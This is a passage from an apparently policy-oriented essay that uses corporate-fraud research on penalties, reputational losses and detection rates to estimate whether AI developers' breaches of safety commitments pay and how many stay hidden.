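Fines are often a small part of what a company loses. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The estimated damage to reputation, which includes lost sales and higher borrowing costs, was more than 7.5 times as large.

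British evidence suggests that how much a breach costs a company depends on who was harmed. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017) measured how share prices reacted when UK regulators announced penalties. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they followed misconduct that hurt customers or investors, not third parties. An earlier version of the paper (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2011) found that share prices, if anything, rose slightly after fines for harming third parties. The researchers concluded in a VoxEU article that regulators should impose much larger penalties in such cases.

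A developer that skips a promised test for biological weapons risks mainly endangers people who have never done business with it. Its customers may even benefit, because they get the new model sooner. Investors might still worry about lawsuits or new regulation, but the British results give little reason to expect the market to punish the company for endangering the public. The company is more likely to lose business over a breach that exposes customers' private data.

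Simply multiplying an SB 53 fine by nine to estimate reputational losses would be a mistake, because the studies compared losses with financial regulators' penalties, and a low legal maximum doesn't make customers care less about a breach. Even if the multiplier did apply, a $1 million fine plus $9 million in reputational losses would give an expected loss of $3.8 million, far below the $26 million gain.

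A contract could change the calculation. Suppose the developer's largest customer has the right to cancel a deal worth $100 million in profit if the developer exceeds the cap. A 38% chance of losing that deal is an expected loss of $38 million, so the breach is no longer profitable. This works only if the customer cares about the cap and is willing to cancel.

This reasoning assumes that someone weighs the risks and benefits of a breach. Nobody seems to have decided to leave Anthropic's filters off for outside workers, so a larger fine wouldn't have deterred anyone, though it might have given the company more reason to check its settings. The same is true of drift, where a penalty mainly makes managers keep count.

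### Estimating the breaches nobody found

The median lag across the 11 cases is about 19 months. That figure probably understates how long breaches last, because those still hidden can't be included. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many AI breaches remain undiscovered, but economists have a way to estimate the number of hidden corporate frauds.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, auditor of the energy company Enron, to study corporate fraud. When Enron's fraud came to light in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had every reason to examine the old accounts closely, and journalists and investors were looking for the next scandal. The researchers compared these companies with others of similar size that had used different auditors, counting only misconduct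 that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

The method rests on two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients. If both hold, the share of fraud that normally comes to light is:

rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

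The study's figures imply that about 14.4% of the former Andersen clients had to correct errors in earlier accounts that were more than clerical, compared with 4.9% of the others. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so normal scrutiny had caught about a third of such cases.

Other measures of misconduct gave detection rates between 29% and 52%. The best estimate, which combines the two measures best suited to the method, is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. So for every fraud that is detected, about two others stay hidden. The economists also estimate that 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They use "fraud" loosely, because companies usually settle these cases before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

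The assumption about Andersen's clients is fairly well supported. Before 2001, they scored no worse than other companies on several measures of suspicious accounting. The researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups.

Dyck and colleagues assume that scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients, but they acknowledge that it almost certainly did not. If it exposed only 80%, the normal detection rate would be about 26%, not 33%, so the study probably underestimates how much fraud stays hidden.

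The latest edition of ACFE's data covers 2,402 frauds, and includes only those that investigators found. The typical case lasted 12 months. A third were discovered within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 23 months for those by owners or executives.

Tips exposed 43% of the cases, almost three times as many as internal audits, the next most common route. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors supplied about a third. Employees' tips therefore exposed nearly a quarter of all cases, somewhat more than the 17% in the 2010 study of corporate fraud, which covered large companies and used different methods.

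### How far fraud resembles a broken safety promise

For both fraud and broken safety promises, the best evidence is usually in internal records, and colleagues are often the first to know. ACFE's finding that frauds by executives last longest fits the Volkswagen case, where managers had approved the software.

But ACFE studies people who enrich themselves at their employer's expense, so the employer wants to catch them. A company that breaks a safety promise may benefit from doing so, which gives its managers less reason to look. Breaches that managers would rather not find therefore probably last longer than ACFE's median of 12 months.

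Securities fraud is a closer match, because the company itself misleads outsiders. But lawyers look for misstatements whenever a large company's share price drops sharply, and a skipped safety test may never cause such a drop. Fraud also has a legal definition, while people can argue for months about whether an AI company broke its promise.

Some safety promises are easier to check than a company's accounts. The detection rate may be well above a third when the limit and the test result are both public, as in xAI's case, but it is probably lower when the breach involves a secret customer list or an unrecorded approval.

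These promises are also so new that some breaches may not have been found yet. With only the three weak routes to discovery from the earlier example, about a quarter of the breaches that began in January 2024 would still be hidden in December 2026.
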